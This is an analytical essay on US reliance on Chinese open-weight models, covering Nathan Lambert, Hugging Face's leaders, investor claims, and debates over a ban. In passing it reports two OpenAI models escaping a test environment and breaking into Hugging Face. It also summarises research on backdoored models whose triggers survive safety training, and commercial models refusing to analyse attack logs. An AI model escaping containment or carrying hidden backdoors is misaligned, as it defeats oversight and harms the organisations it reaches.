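Ai2's Olmo 3, released in November 2025, comes closest to the kind of model that ATOM wants. Ai2 published the training data and versions of the model saved during training, as the software developer Simon Willison noted. If Olmo 3 gives a strange answer about Taiwan, a developer can search the training data for examples that might have caused it. But Lambert told Ball in March 2026 that his work at Ai2, whose budgets were around $100 million, was "totally falling behind the frontier". Developers who want to be able to inspect a model this way therefore have to accept a less capable one.

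Ergo doesn't remove that choice. Lambert welcomed it because it comes from a trusted American partner, but its open weights alone give customers no more proof of safety than Qwen's do. Ergo customers rely on Amazon's reputation and on being able to sue Amazon in an American court.

In April 2026 Lambert and Brand toured China's leading AI labs. Lambert wrote in *Interconnects* that he was returning "with great humility" after a warm welcome. Brand later recalled teams of two or three hundred researchers in their mid-twenties who all wanted to make one model really good. By July Lambert had come to think that Chinese labs get better models for their money than American labs do, perhaps because of how they train their researchers, or because pay is lower. If he is right, American labs will have to spend more than Chinese labs to catch up.

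Lambert published a farewell to Ai2 in June 2026, and in October he introduced Trillium Labs, which he describes in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) as his new post-training non-profit. This changes his stake in the argument. He no longer has Olmo to promote, but post-training researchers need open models to work on, and many of the best are Chinese.

### American replacements without a ban

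By mid-2026, officials in Washington were discussing restrictions on powerful open models. In July, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that the government would most likely ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model much more capable than GLM-5.2. He thought the first such model would probably be Chinese, so a rule about dangerous capabilities would quickly become mixed up with China policy.

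Lambert's main objection to an American ban is that the models would remain available everywhere else, so law-abiding American companies would lose them while criminals could still download them. Lambert and Brand discussed a recent case at Hugging Face, whose staff had tried to use GPT and Claude to analyse an attack by an AI agent. Both models' safeguards blocked the work, so the staff used GLM. Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could limit open models, and that governments are far from reaching one.

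A ban would also hurt companies that have built on Chinese models, because their business plans assume that better versions will keep coming. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would also be a "big problem for doing research", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Supporters of restrictions often argue that Chinese labs copy American models through distillation, and Anthropic has accused several of doing so. Lambert accepts that Chinese labs train on answers from Claude and GPT, but thinks this gains them only a few months on particular skills. He calls Anthropic's campaign "regulatory capture", because the company would benefit if the government banned its Chinese competitors.

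Lambert wants American replacements for Chinese models to give developers another choice, but he opposes a ban because it would take away the best choice many of them have. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) argues that the popularity of Chinese models shows how little America has invested in open ones, and that the government should support American open models. In July, Lambert proposed an American release as a way to prevent a ban, reasoning that if Microsoft or Meta published a comparable model, politicians would stop treating open models as a purely Chinese problem.

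If the real shortage is of talent, a ban on Chinese models would not quickly produce a better American model, even if it brought American labs more customers. American companies would have to use weaker models in the meantime. Protectionists could argue that the labs need those customers, and in his May 2025 post Lambert himself called companies' reluctance to use Chinese models a big opportunity for Western labs.

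Lambert's op-ed with Xu is less careful than his other writing. They present open models as safer because engineers can examine them and "tune out" behaviours such as censorship, but Perplexity's retrained R1 shows that this approach has limits. Most of these models are also only open-weight, and Lambert had argued in 2025 that nobody could fully establish their safety without the training data.

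He has also become more worried about cyberattacks. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been more or less "fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos, a model known for its hacking ability, that April. He pointed out that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and had been free to download for over a month with little sign of harm. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that October, Lambert largely stood by this but admitted he was nervous and doubted that "fine" was the right word. In November he called a major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model "a matter of when, not if".

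On 2 December he said that one such attack could lead the government to cut off access to Chinese models. He still thought a cutoff would be bad policy, but he saw the risk of one as a reason to want American models like Ergo soon.

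## How do Hugging Face's leaders and investors judge the dependence on Chinese models?

Clément Delangue, co-founder and chief executive of Hugging Face, warned in late 2024 that building applications on Chinese models was risky because of their censorship. By the summer of 2026 he was citing Chinese labs as an example of openness and opposing American plans to restrict their models. Investors have mostly worried about whether Chinese labs will keep publishing better models for the companies that depend on them.

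### What Delangue said in 2024 and in 2026

Delangue gave his warning on a French podcast when people on social media were laughing at DeepSeek's model, which would write a history of the 1980s but stop at Tiananmen, according to ITdaily's *Hugging Face concerned about ‘censored’ Chinese open source models*. Delangue thought the problem was more serious. If China became by far the strongest country in AI, he said, it could spread "certain cultural aspects" that the West might not want. He didn't want any one or two countries to be much stronger than the rest, an objection that also applies to the United States.

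In August 2026 he told CNBC that China was "clearly dominating on open models". He said it might also lead in the most capable models of any kind by the end of that year or the next. Quartz reports that he credited Chinese developers' habit of sharing their work and criticised American labs for "building in silos".

By his own account, the situation he had feared in 2024 was much closer. But he now advised American labs to share more, because he thought they would fall behind otherwise. He did not retract the earlier warning in any of his reported remarks from that summer, and he seems to have stopped stressing it without changing his mind. He wanted AI to spread among many countries, which could explain both positions, because more open American models would also reduce the dependence on China.

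Delangue came closest to a reversal in an interview broadcast on 2 August, CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026). In a Chinese translation from state television, carried in 大河网's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功”* (2026), he says that a model of Chinese origin is completely safe to use inside the United States because anyone can modify it and run it themselves. The claim is roughly true of user data, but not of censorship stored in the weights.

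### The breach and the steel mill

The interview was about a break-in in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Staff had more than 17,000 logged events to analyse, but commercial American models refused to process them because the logs contained attack code, according to The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face*. Staff instead ran a version of GLM 5.2 that Nvidia had adapted. Running it on their own machines also kept exposed passwords and other private data inside the company.

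The episode is a good argument for having a capable model that no supplier can restrict. It's a weaker argument for Chinese models in particular, since a similarly capable and unrestricted American open model would have worked just as well. It also has little bearing on censorship, because a model doesn't need to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown frankly to sort through server logs.

Delangue wants governments not to regulate model weights. He compares weights to steel, online model services to engine suppliers, and finished applications to cars, and says, "We don't regulate steel, we crash-test cars." On this view, a hiring tool must obey employment law whatever model it runs on. He favours some rules, such as compulsory disclosure when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. But The Next Web reports that he thinks limits on weights would hurt safety researchers, who need to examine the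 weights, and startups that serve languages the large companies ignore.

The comparison to steel is too favorable to model weights, because a steelmaker can certify what is in the metal, whereas Alibaba keeps Qwen's training data private. Delangue's description of weights as "raw research output" hardly fits a model that has finished post-training. Under his scheme, the company selling the finished chatbot would have to catch any censorship. Employment law sets a standard for hiring tools, but no comparable law covers how a chatbot should answer questions about Tiananmen.

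Hugging Face also has a lot to lose from restrictions on Chinese models. They account for more of its downloads than models from any other country, and its annual recurring revenue has passed $100 million, according to *Hugging Face's CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (Taha, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to the acquisition in September 2026. About $11.9 billion of the total is the purchase price, and $1 billion is shares to keep staff from leaving. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* adds that Nvidia named possible government limits on Chinese-originated models as a risk to the business. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

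Hugging Face already earned its money from hosting models in 2024, so Delangue's warning that year went against his company's interest. That makes the warning more persuasive than his later praise, which served that interest but may still be right.

### Do 80 percent of startups use Chinese models?

The investor remark people quote most often comes from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a large Silicon Valley venture-capital firm. In August 2025, he estimated for The Economist an 80 percent chance that a startup pitching to the firm was using "a Chinese open-source model."

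The claim became broader as others repeated it. In Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory*, Lambert cited the quotation to support his view that most American startups begin with Chinese models, and applied it to the companies in Casado's portfolio. By 2026, a blog post, *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing*, had extended it to "any given startup".

The figure is much more plausible as a share of the startups that use open models. If it covered every startup, at most one in five could be using only ChatGPT, Claude and other non-Chinese models. As a share of open-model users, it is close to the 70 percent that Lambert and Brand found among new public derivatives, a count that also excludes anyone who uses only closed models.

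The difference is large. Take 1,000 startups, and suppose for illustration that 250 of them use open models:

| Reading of "80 percent" | Calculation | Startups using a Chinese model |
|---|---|---|
| Of all startups | 0.8 × 1,000 | 800 |
| Of those using open models | 0.8 × 250 | 200 |

On the narrower reading, at least 62.5 percent of startups would have to use open models for half of all startups to be using Chinese ones, because 80 percent of 62.5 is 50. Either way, the figure is one investor's impression of the companies that come to one firm. It also doesn't show how much each company depends on its Chinese model, since a startup may use Qwen to sort emails and Claude for everything else.

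Others at a16z have been openly worried. According to Fortune (2025), Anjney Midha, then a general partner, told a conference in Riyadh that the most powerful open models were "really China's game right now", apart from those of the French company Mistral and a few small American ones. The firm's promotional text for a podcast episode, a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), does raise censorship, warning that values encoded in Chinese weights will shape how billions of devices interpret Tiananmen Square and free speech. But it also claims that DeepSeek is inside "every major US company", so it is better read as advertising than as evidence.

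### Sequoia's worry about the next model

In *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, Sequoia Capital, another venture-capital firm, makes a more careful case. A company can keep using a Chinese model it has downloaded, but it will need the next version to keep up with competitors who adopt it. Sequoia predicts that if Chinese labs stopped publishing their best work, "existing products will not break. They will fall behind."

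New Chinese models also help to train Western ones. The American lab Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then started fine-tuning it with examples generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The American companies that make GPT and Claude prohibit using their models' answers this way. An American lab can therefore legally train on a Chinese model's answers but not on those of the best American models, even if the Chinese model gained some of its ability by copying them.

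If the Chinese releases stopped, a company that switched to Amazon's Ergo would lose at most two months of progress, based on Lambert's estimates of how far Ergo and the Chinese models trail the best closed models. It would also have to pay for the switch and accept Amazon's revenue-sharing licence. This loss is smaller than Sequoia implies, provided that Amazon or another American company keeps releasing models of that quality.

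Sequoia cites a Reuters report that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to advanced models, including unreleased ones, but had announced no final policy. The export controls that China drafted in October 2026 would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The Qwen models already on Hugging Face should therefore be safe. But new models would still need a licence, giving officials a formal way to hold one back. The draft makes an abrupt stop look less likely while still supporting Sequoia's point that access depends on regulators.

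Beijing also has reasons to let the releases continue. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", which would be hard if China withheld the models. They also say Chinese developers run at heavy losses with state support, so a gradual move to paid licences seems more likely than a complete stop to releases. However, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warned in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the government's support was not guaranteed to last.

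Sequoia's other concern is backdoors. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger would probably never see the hidden behaviour. Research has shown that such behaviour can survive fine-tuning and even training designed to expose it. Sequoia argues that having a model's weights isn't enough to rule out a backdoor, though it doesn't accuse Qwen or Kimi of containing one. It considers this risk acceptable for many consumer products but not for defence, intelligence or critical infrastructure.

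This argument, like Lambert's similar one, also applies to American open-weight models, so Sequoia is in effect recommending that sensitive users choose a supplier they trust. Political censorship is easier to test for, because everyone knows which subjects to try. Sequoia never mentions such censorship in its essay, although it does complain that outsiders can't tell what data a lab filtered out.

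The essay's main proposal is that American frontier labs sell the right to train on their models' answers. Only verified companies from the United States and allied countries could buy it. Sales would come with audits, a delay before the newest models were included, and possibly no access to the most dangerous biological and cyber abilities. If the labs wouldn't sell voluntarily, the government could make selling a condition of major AI contracts. Sequoia would stand to gain, because some of the AI companies it invests in might well want to buy these rights. Still, the plan would address the dependence directly, unlike a ban on Chinese models.

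### The fight over a ban

In July 2026, reports that American officials were considering a ban on Chinese open-weight AI started a public dispute. Nearly 200 startups in a new group, the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump on 22 July asking for targeted safeguards instead. They warned that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). Y Combinator, which invests in many startups, also signed.

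Larger companies followed two days later with a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. PPC Land counted 77 signatories, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and DoorDash. The Next Web called OpenAI "conspicuously absent", but Fortune (2026) found it on an expanded list. Nvidia later put the total at more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike also signed, despite its findings about insecure code from DeepSeek's R1.

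The signatories' reported arguments were about money, access and security. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, told Fortune that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" at a time when every company was spending heavily on AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said open models strengthen cybersecurity and speed up innovation. Nvidia sells the chips that many of these models run on.

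Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wrote that barring American businesses from using such models would shield American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals or the Chinese military. He wants the United States to keep advanced chips from China and act against large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before its release.

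Amodei is concerned about military power, repression by authoritarian governments, and the use of AI in cyberattacks or biological attacks. He doesn't discuss what Qwen tells an American customer about Taiwan. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Wide access did help a defender in the Hugging Face breach, but Amodei expects biology to be different, because a virus could spread much faster than a population could be vaccinated against it.

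Amodei's proposals could still hurt a company that builds on Qwen. If chip controls and action against distillation worked as he hopes, later Qwen models would be weaker, and the company would suffer much the same loss that Sequoia fears Beijing could cause. Testing could also effectively ban Chinese models if Chinese labs refused to take part and American companies couldn't use untested models. Amodei acknowledges that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks Beijing might cooperate out of self-interest.

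### What the House committees want

The two House committees that questioned Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash made 12 recommendations in November 2026. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the recommendations would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and would have the government evaluate the models systematically. The committees also want an "AI bill of materials", which IANS says would help buyers identify the models behind a product and their origins. With such a list, Cursor's customers would have known about Kimi from the beginning.

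The committees compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees point out that models are harder to trace than equipment, but DoorDash's answers suggest that they are often much easier to replace, since there is no hardware to remove.

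Four of the committees' five findings cover how widely companies use the models, why they choose them, alleged copying, and Beijing's commercial strategy. The fifth covers the models' growing abilities and behaviour that ordinary tests may miss. The chairmen come close to discussing censorship in their foreword. They write that a company adopting a model also takes on its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices", and that those developers increasingly "answer to Beijing".

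Much of their security evidence has little to do with ordinary commercial use. They cite a Chinese military tender that required DeepSeek, and attacks on South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Neither example shows that Airbnb's copy of Qwen is dangerous.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts more weight on politics. CNAS (2026) warned in June that widespread use of Chinese AI would embed security flaws and the Communist Party's ideology in foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". This describes inherited censorship well, since a developer can pass it on without any instruction from China. But CNAS presents it alongside economic leverage and espionage, which are separate risks that need their own evidence.

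Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 Washington had not imposed a general ban and was relying on procurement limits, technical defences and support for American competitors. A bill that advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees' proposals in November were only recommendations, and on 2 December Lambert still described a cutoff as a possibility. A private American company could apparently still build on Qwen, but one seeking federal work had good reason to check which models its products contained.
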